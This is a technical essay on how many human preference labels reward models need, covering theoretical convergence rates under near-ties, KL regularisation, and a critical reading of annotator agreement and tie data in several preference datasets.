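Suppose the reward gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the constant times K/λ is 0.01. The best cut-off is then about 0.37, and the guarantee is 78%. Quadrupling the number of labels halves K but raises the guarantee only to 82.5%. In general, if the share of near-ties follows the Tsybakov condition, the guaranteed misordering rate falls like n^(−a/(2(2+a))). With a = 1 this is n^(−1/6), so halving the guaranteed rate takes 64 times as many labels. Even with no near-ties, the rate falls only like n^(−1/2). The bound falls this slowly partly because it doesn't use localization and partly because it counts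 every misordered near-tie as a full mistake.

Halving the connectivity has the same effect on the bound as dividing the number of labels by four. Pukdee and colleagues tested this in their simulation with 16 items by varying the rejected responses from mostly poor to mostly good. Both extremes lowered the connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, because the two rewards that are hardest to tell apart may be unrelated to the true one.

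They then chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when they had multiplied the true rewards by a large factor to widen the gaps, but made no difference when the gaps were small. It seems that near-ties and poor coverage are separate obstacles, and that removing one helps only if the other isn't already limiting accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran experiments on real data. They trained four linear rewards on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, using test labels from a strong reward model.

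| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but the highest connectivity, and it ranks above both safety-focused datasets in accuracy. UltraFeedback ranks first, with wider gaps than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires both wide gaps and high connectivity.

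The evidence for connectivity is better than the evidence for gaps. The gaps in the table come from the learned rewards rather than from human preferences, and they probably reflect how widely each fitted reward spreads its scores. If they were true Bradley–Terry gaps, an average of 9 to 11 would mean a win probability above 99.9%, which is implausible for human preferences. UltraFeedback also had a built-in advantage because the test pairs came from the same dataset. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and gaps, and PKU-SafeRLHF is no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

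Other recent guarantees have the same slow rate. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes a linear reward and data that cover all its features, and shows that the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by order n^(−1/2). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies training the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It bounds excess loss and pairwise accuracy by the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels and typically falls like n^(−1/2). Its upper bounds hold even when win probabilities are arbitrarily close to 0 or 100%.

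### Fast rates from KL regularisation

There are proofs of 1/n rates for RLHF that need no limit on near-ties. They measure success differently. In practice, developers don't train the chatbot to produce only the response with the highest reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference model, and maximise

average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the reference model

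A large η means a weak penalty. The optimal chatbot's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times exp(η × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This shifts probability toward better responses, but the chatbot still produces worse ones some of the time.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed why this helps. When the learned reward changes slightly, the policy (the set of probabilities for producing each response) changes slightly too, whereas a rule that always picks the top response can switch abruptly. Near the optimum of a smooth objective, a small deviation lowers the objective in proportion to the deviation's square. They prove that the loss in the penalised objective is at most η times the mean squared error of the learned reward, averaged over the responses of a policy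 between the learned and the optimal one. The squared error can fall like 1/n for any mixture of win probabilities, so this loss can too. Earlier analyses had bounded the loss by the error itself, which falls only like n^(−1/2).

Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model produces equally often. The true reward gap is 0.04, the learned gap is −0.04, and η is 5. Always picking the response with the higher learned reward loses 0.04. Under the penalty, the optimal policy picks the better response 55% of the time and the learned policy picks it 45% of the time, which loses only 0.004 in the penalised objective. Halving both gaps would halve the first loss but reduce the second to a quarter. Near-ties do little harm here because the optimal policy picks the two responses almost equally often.

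Zhao and colleagues prove that a loss of ε can be reached with a number of labels proportional to η/ε when ε is small, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better order than the smaller of these two. The penalty therefore reduces the number of labels needed only when ε is below about 1/η. With η = 10 and constants left out, reaching a loss of 0.001 takes 10,000 labels instead of a million, but reaching a loss of 0.1 takes the same number with or without the penalty. The bound also contains a factor of exp(B), where B is the largest reward. This factor is about 22,000 for B = 10, and it reflects how little the Bradley–Terry loss curves for near-certain pairs.

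These results assume that the training data covers the responses that the optimal policy favours. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the analysis to the reversed KL penalty and measures coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model. For the usual penalty and rewards between −1 and 1, this ratio can reach about 7 when η = 1 and almost 500 million when η = 10. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), coverage of this kind is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a similar condition for tasks with several steps.

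Collecting new comparisons during training can reduce the number of extra labels needed when coverage is poor. Zhao and colleagues label some responses from the reference model, train an intermediate policy, and then label responses from that policy. Poor coverage then adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that developers can also keep sampling from the current best policy. The total loss over T rounds then grows like log T, while the traditional lower bound without the penalty is of order √T.

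*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with a fixed set of pairs from the reference model and a large enough n, no method can guarantee that the KL divergence between the optimal and the learned policy falls faster than 1/n. Kang's exponential rate doesn't contradict this, because a learned reward can rank the best response first long before it reproduces all the probabilities of the optimal policy.

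The fast rate under a penalty doesn't carry over to regret. In the example with two responses, even the policy that is optimal under the penalty picks the worse one 45% of the time and gives up 0.018 of reward on average, which the penalised objective doesn't count as a loss. To bring this shortfall below ε for every possible gap, η must grow in proportion to 1/ε. The required number of labels, η/ε, then grows as 1/ε², which is the slow rate again. Developers who keep η fixed can therefore approach the optimum of the penalised objective at the fast rate however many near-ties the data contain, but how fast they can find the best response still depends on how often another response is nearly as good.

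## How often are human preference labels close to a tie?

Finding out directly whether a pair is a near-tie takes many votes on that one pair. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard approximation for the number of votes needed to distinguish a win probability from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

It takes about 260 votes on a pair to distinguish a 60% win probability from a coin flip, about 1,050 for 55%, and about 26,000 for 51%. Preference datasets typically have one to five votes per pair, so the available measurements of the preference margin are indirect.

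### Stated strength in the HelpSteer datasets

Annotators for HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset with six grades of preference, judged pairs in four parts: General, STEM, Code and Multilingual. Wang and colleagues found that the final labels in the first three parts cluster near −2 and +2, the middle grade in each direction. The Multilingual labels cluster near zero, as do those in the team's older dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

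Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts and may have trained them to give stronger judgments, while another company, Translated, supplied those for the Multilingual part. Alternatively, the prompts may have been easier. The Multilingual and HelpSteer2 prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, and models may differ less on simple requests. But the Code prompts also come from ShareGPT, and their labels cluster near −2 and +2, so the source of the prompts can't fully explain the difference. If the choice of company does affect the grades, a "2" from one company's annotators may mean the same as a "1" from another's.

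Even a perfectly calibrated grade would measure something different from the preference margin. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone may call the other slightly better, so the stated preference is weak but the win probability is near 100%. If half of all readers strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, every stated preference is strong but the win probability is 50%.

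Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, removed zero labels before training their models. This reduced the HelpSteer3 training set from 38,459 pairs to 36,299 and the HelpSteer2 training set from 8,677 to 6,766, so 5.6% and 22.0% of the labels, respectively, were zero. They describe no other exclusion at this step. The HelpSteer2 totals confirm that they had not dropped any pairs earlier, because the 8,677 training pairs and 448 validation pairs add up to the 9,125 pairs in the released dataset.

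The labels have a standard deviation of 1.72 in HelpSteer2 and 1.95 in HelpSteer3, and these ties explain most of the difference. Among pairs with a winner, the typical strength (the root mean square of the grades) is almost the same in both datasets, at about 1.9 and 2.0.

### What the HelpSteer filter removes

The NVIDIA team kept only the three closest grades for each pair, and dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart. Annotators could not choose zero, so two kept grades can favour different responses only if one is −1 and the other is +1. A zero label therefore always comes from three "slightly better" grades that split two to one. When the label is not zero, all three kept grades favour the same response.

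This rule misses many near-ties. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair, and every annotator calls one response or the other "slightly better." With three annotators, the votes split two to one 75% of the time, and the pair gets a zero. With four, it gets a zero only if they split two to two, which happens 37.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the pair never gets a zero. The evenly split pairs that don't get a zero are recorded with a winner and three unanimous votes. The rule can also discard pairs on which annotators hold strong, opposing views, and many of those would have win probabilities near 50% too. The shares of 5.6% and 22.0% therefore don't estimate how common near-ties were among the pairs that annotators saw.

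After removing the zeros, Khorasani and colleagues found one pair in each training set in which the two responses were identical, yet one was labeled the winner.

Wang and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 and 0.88 for HelpSteer2. This statistic compares the squared differences between two annotators' grades with those expected if the grades were paired at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. But the filter limits how much the kept votes can differ, so kappa would be about 0.65 even if every set of three were as spread out as the rule permits and the grades varied as much overall as they do in HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high value, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

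Khorasani and colleagues tested whether choices are more reliable when grades are stronger. For each HelpSteer3 pair with at least three votes, they held out one annotator's vote and checked whether the others all favoured the same response. If so, they recorded whether the held-out annotator favoured it too.

| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Held-out annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
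| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

In the released votes, annotators almost never disagree, and they never do when the preference is more than slight. But these votes appear to be the three that survived the filter, which would guarantee the 100% figures. An annotator can disagree with two others only if both of them voted "slightly better", because any stronger vote would put the three more than two points apart, which the filter doesn't allow.

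The published counts support this. If every pair has three votes, a unanimous pair contributes three held-out votes to the table. A pair that splits two to one contributes only the dissenting vote, because setting aside either of the other votes leaves two that disagree. The 7,165 held-out votes came from 2,467 pairs, which would give 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The 118 dissenting votes are 3.65% of 3,236, the same as the disagreement in the first row, so the test mostly recounts the zero labels.

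Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't imply universal agreement, since the test includes only cases where the remaining annotators agree. They don't discuss the earlier filter, which is the bigger problem. The small repeat experiment is better evidence that preference strength matters. When people judged the same pairs again after three days, they repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

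### What agreement between two annotators measures

Suppose two randomly drawn annotators each choose one of two responses, with no tie option. They choose the same one with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2δ²

The agreement rate over many pairs therefore measures the average of δ², and very different sets of pairs can have the same average. For example, two annotators agree 59% of the time if every pair has a win probability of 71%, but also if 18% of pairs are unanimous and the other 82% are exact ties.

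An agreement rate A does limit the accuracy ceiling, which must lie between

A and 1/2 + √((A − 1/2)/2)

For A = 59%, the ceiling ranges from 59%, if every pair is either unanimous or an exact tie, to 71%, if all pairs are equally clear.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair on a five-point scale that includes a tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. That figure includes pairs that only one expert called a tie, so the experts chose opposite winners on fewer than 50.1% of pairs, and the formula for two options doesn't apply.

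The two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts, on 2,885 comparisons (27.6%). Jha reports that the crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these, so all four annotators gave the same label on only about 21% of the dataset. If annotators had only two options and win probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, all four would agree on 40% of comparisons. Part of the shortfall comes from the tie option, which gives people another way to disagree.

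On 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons, the experts unanimously chose one response and the crowdworkers unanimously chose the other. Jha repeated the analysis on votes for MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions for chatbots. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same comparisons. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels in 30.5% and chose opposite winners in 8.5%.

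Jha interprets these reversals as evidence that it matters whom developers hire. But with only two votes per group, the results depend heavily on chance. If the experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes and every pair had a win probability of 80%, then, leaving ties aside, the two groups would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs on which both were unanimous. The reversal rates are therefore no higher than ordinary disagreement could produce. In another of Jha's experiments, three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, which is somewhat better evidence of a real difference between the groups.

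Jha also found that expert and crowd labels disagreed about as often when the models being compared were similar in quality as when they were far apart. With a rule for settling split votes, the labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of those in the middle group and 51.4% of those from the most widely separated models. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the difference between two models' ratings is only weakly related to how often users declare a draw. A better model can still produce a response that readers find hard to distinguish from a worse model's.

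Few datasets allow this kind of analysis. Jha considered two more but could use neither. In PRISM, only one person judges each conversation, and the original HelpSteer2 release contains averaged scores without each annotator's individual scores.

### Agreement on paintings and slides

More votes per pair show in more detail how divided people are, but the best examples compare images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each of 1,836 pairs on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and could choose either painting or a tie. All five experts gave the same answer in 42.4% of cases, and at least four did in 65.6%.

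With two options and evenly spread win probabilities, those shares would be 33% and 67%. The experts judging the paintings were unanimous more often than that, but in more than a third of the judgments, at most three experts were on the same side. The researchers deliberately chose good, medium and poor paintings, so many pairs differed widely in quality. Two responses from similar chatbots would probably be closer in quality.

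*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes 4,270 human comparisons of PowerPoint slides in which AI agents had rebuilt figures from scientific papers. Annotators chose one slide or declared a tie. The paper reports that independent annotators agreed 59% of the time.

The paper also uses a language model to score every slide out of 100 and reports how often people preferred the slide with the higher score. The table uses the average of three scoring runs and leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties.

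| Difference in score | Human preferences | People preferred the higher-scoring slide |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 624 | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,090 | 90.9% |

Pooling pairs with similar score differences gives an estimate of their average win probability, even with only one vote per pair. About 13% of the human preferences fall in the first row, where the average is close to 50%, but these pairs aren't necessarily near-ties. If people can tell which of two slides is better but the language model's scores don't reflect it, individual pairs could have win probabilities of 10% and 90% that average out to about 50%. The last row is more informative because an average of 90.9% is possible only if most of its pairs have a clear winner.

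Across all rows, people preferred the higher-scoring slide 75% of the time. But 59% agreement would limit any predictor to 71% accuracy, so the two figures can't both come from the same comparisons with ties excluded. The agreement rate was probably calculated by counting a tie against a preference as a disagreement, or from a harder set of slides. Either way, it understates how clear the comparisons with a winner were.

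### Does the same person choose the same way twice?

Two annotators can disagree because they have different tastes or because each of them is unsure. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish these causes. In the three-day experiment, people repeated 68% of their choices. A person should agree with their own earlier choice at least as often as with a random other person's, since their own two choices reflect the same taste. Agreement between people on those pairs was therefore probably no higher than 68%, which would put the accuracy ceiling at 80% or less. This limit is rough, given the size of the experiment.

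The painting experts were more consistent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between. The experts made the same choice on 78.3% to 93.3% of the repeated pairs, depending on the person. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles made up between 0.10% and 4.47% of each expert's triples, compared with 25% for random choices without ties.

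The experts could have done better because they were specialists and had already seen all the paintings in a rating task. They may also have remembered their earlier choices, since a gap of ten pairs lasts only about four minutes at a typical 21 to 28 seconds per pair. The three-day gap is a better model for separate labelling sessions, but we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference is due to memory and how much to the material.

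High consistency doesn't rule out near-ties. If half of the annotators always choose the first response and the other half always choose the second, each is perfectly consistent, but the pair is an exact tie. Low consistency is more conclusive, because annotators who often change their minds can't produce a win probability near 100%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't reflect a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and an annotator who must pick one of two responses may do the same. A win probability near 50% can therefore mean that people weakly prefer each response about equally often, that they have strong but opposing preferences, or that they don't care, and the labels don't show which.

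Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent annotators affect harmfulness data, in which people rate items on a 100-point scale instead of comparing responses. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. If the same is true of pairwise labels, inconsistent annotators could make a near-tie look like a preference or move a win probability across 50%, whereas random choices would only pull it towards 50%.

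### Declared ties

Tie rates vary widely between datasets, partly because a "tie" arises in different ways.

| Data | Share of ties | Source of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, training set | 5.6% | three slight preferences split two to one |
| HelpSteer2, training set | 22.0% | three slight preferences split two to one |
| Chatbot Arena, median model pair | 11.4% | the user declares it |
| Rebuilt slides | 30.0% | the annotator declares it |
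| Paintings, by expert | 0 to 25.7% | the expert declares it |

In the last row, tie rates vary widely between experts, even though the five experts in each group judged the same pairs of paintings. Some never declared a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of their judgments. Zhao, Lin and colleagues also found that experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and suggest that frequent ties can obscure real differences in quality. Whether an annotator declares a tie seems to depend as much on their threshold for seeing a difference as on the pair.

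On the slides, the tie rate also depended on the AI system. Annotators declared a tie in 15% of comparisons involving one version of GPT-5.5 and in 43% of those involving one version of Claude Opus 4.6. Fan and colleagues told annotators to mark whether both answers in a tie had succeeded or both had failed. This distinction is useful because two good answers may be nearly the same text, while two useless ones may be bad for unrelated reasons.

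Lee found that closely matched models in Chatbot Arena tied more often. Among pairs whose win rates, excluding ties, were within 10 percentage points of 50%, the median tie rate was 21.1%, compared with 11.4% among all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.58.

Lee's result appears to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding about draws. It is based on far fewer model pairs, only a handful of which were closely matched. The closely matched pairs may also have differed from the rest in their prompts or in the habits of the users who judged them. I give more weight to Tang and colleagues' larger sample, but neither analysis was designed to explain the other's result.

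Leaving out ties also makes the remaining preferences look clearer. If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, a tie rate of τ multiplies the margin by 1 − τ. For example, a 60% win rate with 21.1% ties becomes 57.9%. In Lee's data, counting ties this way lowered the 10th percentile of the model margins from 0.133 to 0.105.

### Close models and close responses

Lee's main analysis used tens of thousands of votes to measure how far win rates between pairs of models are from 50%. It doesn't measure how often individual responses are nearly tied. The table shows the share of comparisons with a margin of at most 0.10, meaning a win rate between 40% and 60%, excluding ties.

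| Data | What each margin describes | Minimum votes | Comparisons | Margin at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | two models, over all prompts | 200 | 34 | 17.6% |
| BigCodeArena (program code) | two models, over all prompts | 10 | 66 | 41% |
| Pick-a-Pic (generated images) | two models on one prompt | 10 | 5,016 | 14.2% |

Each margin in the first two rows averages over many pairs of responses. Suppose one model always writes better poems and the other always writes better code, and users ask for each equally often. Each model then wins 50% of the time, although no pair of responses is close. The share of model pairs that are closely matched could therefore be much higher than the share of response pairs that are near-ties.

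Two models can also differ by a large margin even when many of their individual response pairs are near-ties. The median margin among the Arena model pairs was 0.321, so the better model typically won about 82% of decisive votes. That result could come from response pairs that all have a win probability of 82%, or from a mixture in which 64% of pairs unanimously favor the better model and 36% are exact ties. The average of |δ| over individual pairs can't be smaller than the margin between the two models, so the accuracy ceiling for such a pair of models is at least 82% on decisive votes.

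That limit probably doesn't apply to typical Arena comparisons. Only 34 model pairs had enough votes, and Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tended to get more votes. The 17.6% is only six of those pairs. Lee's resampling gives a range of 0.057 to 0.186 for the 10th percentile of the margins, so the true share of closely matched pairs could be considerably lower or higher.

Pick-a-Pic comes closest to measuring near-ties because its margins are for a single prompt. They may still average over different images, since a model can generate several for the same prompt. A bigger problem is that some comparisons have only ten votes. With ten votes, a margin of at most 0.10 means a result of 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6. A comparison with a win probability of 50% produces one of these results 66% of the time, so it often looks more decisive than it is. A comparison with a win probability of 80% produces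 one of them 12% of the time. If every comparison had ten votes and a win probability of 80%, the measured share of near-ties would therefore be 12%, close to the 14.2% in the table, even though none of the comparisons were near-ties. Comparisons with more votes are less affected, but the published share doesn't separate them. The code comparisons with few votes have the same problem.

Lee also tried to measure how much preferences between the same two models vary from prompt to prompt. On MT-Bench, where several people judge the same question, the variance of the win rate between prompts was 0.066, a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The variance on Chatbot Arena was 0.102, and Lee concludes that open-ended prompts make preferences about 1.5 times as variable. But more than 99.9% of Arena prompts in the analysis had only one vote for a given pair of models. The win rate on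 such a prompt is always 0% or 100%, so the 0.102 mixes differences between prompts with disagreement between users. The MT-Bench figure is more useful, although it still includes some noise from small numbers of votes. With a standard deviation of 26 points, two models that are level overall can have clear winners on most questions.

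## Do the measurements support slow or fast rates?

Teams that collect preference labels usually report how often two annotators agree. For independent annotators with no tie option, this rate depends only on the average squared preference margin:

agreement = 1/2 + 2 × (average of δ²)

Agreement between annotators depends on the square of the margin, so it barely distinguishes near-ties from exact ties. On a pair with a win probability of 51%, two annotators agree only 0.02 percentage points more often than they would on an exact tie.

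### Four populations with the same agreement

*TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, and contrasts this with a range of 60 to 75%. (Its annotators could also declare ties, so the formula doesn't apply exactly.) An agreement of 73% lies within that range and requires an average δ² of 0.115. Very different populations of pairs meet this requirement:

- **Equally clear:** every win probability is about 84% or 16%.
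- **Ties and landslides:** 54% of pairs are exact ties, and annotators are unanimous on the other 46%.
- **Smooth spread:** reward gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.4.
- **Pile-up:** annotators are unanimous on 18% of pairs. Among the other 82%, the share within t of a coin flip is 1/log₂(1/t).

| Population | Noise exponent a | Accuracy ceiling | Pairs between 49% and 51% | Four out of four annotators agree |
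|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally clear | infinite (Massart) | 84% | 0% | 49.6% |
| Ties and landslides | infinite, if exact ties don't count | 73% | 54% | 52.8% |
| Smooth spread | 1 | 80% | 1.3% | 51.0% |
| Pile-up | 0 | 78% | 12% | 51.6% |

For model classes of limited complexity, the guaranteed rate is about 1/n for the equally clear pairs, n^(−2/3) for the smooth spread and n^(−1/2) for the pile-up. We can't tell from agreement which of these applies. Changing every exact tie in the second population to a 51% preference would raise agreement by about 0.01 points, but it would turn those ties into near-ties with a smallest margin of 0.01.

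The accuracy ceiling is also uncertain. A reward model that predicts 73% of labels correctly has reached the ceiling if the pairs are a mix of ties and landslides, but is 11 points short of it if all the pairs are equally clear. A model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate between annotators, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also showed in simulations. A perfect model always sides with the majority, while a second annotator sometimes doesn't.

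### What more votes per pair reveal

A third vote adds no information about the margins, because three annotators are unanimous with probability 1/4 + 3δ², and the average of this over pairs again depends only on the average of δ². Four are unanimous with probability 1/8 + 3δ² + 2δ⁴, so a fourth vote also reveals the average of δ⁴. A fifth adds nothing more if the order of the two responses is random. Even without the filter, the three to five annotators per pair in HelpSteer3 could therefore reveal at most two numbers about the distribution of margins, the averages of δ² and δ⁴.

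A fourth vote does little to distinguish the smooth spread from the pile-up. Their exponents are very different, but their rates of four-way agreement, in the last column of the table, differ by only about half a percentage point. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 90,000 pairs with four votes each, and a slightly different pile-up would remove the difference.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved the general limit. With m votes per pair, the data depend only on the first m moments of the win probability p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m. They measure the error of an estimated distribution by how far its win probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. No method can guarantee an error below 1/(4m), however many pairs it uses. This is 5 percentage points with five votes per pair and 1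 point with 25. Their method achieves an error of order 1/m if the number of pairs is large enough. A histogram of each pair's share of votes does worse. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives its error as order 1/√m + 1/√N for N pairs, so more pairs can't make up for few votes on each.

The noise exponent depends on much finer detail than this. Suppose we move every win probability in the smooth spread that lies between 49% and 51% to the nearer end of that window. The new population satisfies the Massart condition with m = 0.01, although the average win probability has moved by less than 0.01 points. We could not detect such a change with any realistic number of votes. We can use votes to measure the share of pairs in a window of a given width, but not how that share behaves as the width goes to zero.

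Even the ceiling is hard to estimate from a few votes. Averaging the more popular response's share of the votes over all pairs overestimates it, because chance produces a majority even on an exact tie. With five votes on an exact tie, the larger side gets 69% on average. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that, with m votes per pair, this bias shrinks like 1/m on clear pairs but only like 1/√m near a tie. With five votes per pair, the estimate would be about 85% for the equally clear pairs, whose true ceiling is 84%, and about 83% for the ties and landslides, whose true ceiling is 73%.

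### Can developers check the margin condition?

Luo and colleagues call their margin condition "practical and verifiable through estimated winning probabilities", unlike assumptions about the unknown reward. Developers could estimate these probabilities from repeated votes or a fitted reward model.

Repeated votes have the limits just described, and the condition covers arbitrarily small margins. It also compares the best response to a prompt with each alternative, but a dataset with two responses per prompt doesn't show whether either is the best available.

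A fitted reward model assigns a probability to every pair, but its errors make it hard to tell how many pairs are truly near 50%. Suppose every true reward gap is either 0.1 or −0.1, so that the Massart condition holds. If the errors in the learned gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, those gaps will form a smooth hump around zero. The data will then appear to have a = 1 because of the model's errors rather than people's preferences.

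Checking the model's calibration doesn't solve this. A model is calibrated if, among pairs to which it gives a win probability of 75%, the first response wins 75% of the time. Ushio and colleagues showed that perfectly calibrated probabilities can still give a badly wrong ceiling. For example, if the order of the responses is random, a model that assigns 50% to every pair is calibrated, but its probabilities imply that every pair is an exact tie. A calibrated model can also make ties look like clear preferences. If it can't distinguish exact ties from pairs where everyone prefers the first response, and a group contains equal numbers of both, it may give every pair in the group 75%.

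Ushio and colleagues also found a partial solution, isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve that maps the model's scores to the observed frequencies. With enough data, it estimates the ceiling correctly if the original scores rank the items correctly by their true probabilities. A reward model would therefore need to rank pairs correctly by how close they are to 50%. This is hardest near 50%, where small errors in the model's gaps can change the order.

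Formal tests exist for some simple settings. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient test for linear rules with normally distributed inputs. The test must accept data that satisfy the Massart condition, and whenever it accepts, the learner produces a certificate that its rule is close to the best one. The certificate doesn't measure the margins. Testing can be harder than learning. If every label is a fair coin flip, all rules are equally good and there is nothing to learn, but Goel and colleagues showed that the corresponding testing problem takes more than polynomial time.

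Luo and colleagues' claim is reasonable for a wide window around a tie. With enough votes, developers could estimate the share of prompts on which the preferred response wins less than 60% of the time. They could not verify the theorem's exponent this way.

### Strength, taste and discarded votes

Annotators' stated strength of preference isn't a calibrated probability, so it doesn't remove the need for many votes. Khorasani and colleagues point out that win probabilities determine only the ratio between the reward gap and the amount of noise in people's judgments on that prompt. Doubling both leaves every win probability unchanged. A "much better" rating could therefore reflect a large difference in quality or an easy judgment. The distinction matters for regret, which depends on the size of the gap, but not for pairwise accuracy, which depends only on the win probability.

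Repeated judgments show roughly how predictable choices are at each preference grade. The agreement formula also applies to two choices by the same person, if we treat them as independent draws. With the repeat rates from the three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it gives a ceiling for predicting that person's choices of 59 to 71% for slight preferences and 74 to 85% for strong ones. Even a "much better" judgment seems far from certain. The samples are small, and the true ceilings may be higher because someone who switched to "about the same" would count as inconsistent.

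Another problem is that stable differences in taste look like individual indecision. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the first response, or every person prefers it 60% of the time. With one label per person, the two cases produce identical data, and a reward model without information about the annotator can be at most 60% accurate in either. A model given each annotator's tastes could predict every label in the first case, but its accuracy still couldn't exceed 60% in the second.

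The win probability also depends on who the annotators are. If one group supplies the training labels and another the test labels, some win probabilities may be above 50% in one group and below 50% in the other, and more training labels won't remove the resulting error. A similar mismatch can make a ceiling on accuracy meaningless. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset on which a model beat the supposed ceiling. The original labels came from full-size images, while the annotators who supplied the repeated labels saw smaller versions and were less certain.

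Discarding tie votes also changes the measured agreement between annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other chose a winner. When two annotators both chose a winner, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if both sides win equally often.

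Allowing ties can substantially raise measured agreement between annotators. Suppose half of all pairs have a win probability of 95% and the other half are coin flips. If annotators must choose, two of them agree 70% of the time. If each independently declares a tie on half of the coin-flip pairs, both choose a winner on only a quarter of the coin-flip pairs, and agreement among the remaining votes rises to 82%. The exponent may stay the same, because dropping a fixed share of close pairs reduces the number of pairs in every narrow window around a zero margin by the same factor. It would change only if people became ever more likely to declare a tie as the margin approached zero.

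The rule for settling split votes can matter even more. Jha tried several on MultiPref, and the share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers favoured opposite responses ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule.

### How plausible is each rate?

The best argument for a fast rate requires few measurements. If the density of reward gaps is positive and finite at zero, then a = 1, which gives the n^(−2/3) rate for model classes of limited complexity. Exact ties don't add to excess error, so a high tie rate is not evidence against a fast rate. The measurements are all consistent with a = 1, and no dataset has shown what a larger exponent would require, which is a density that falls to zero at a gap of zero or a band around zero that contains no gaps.

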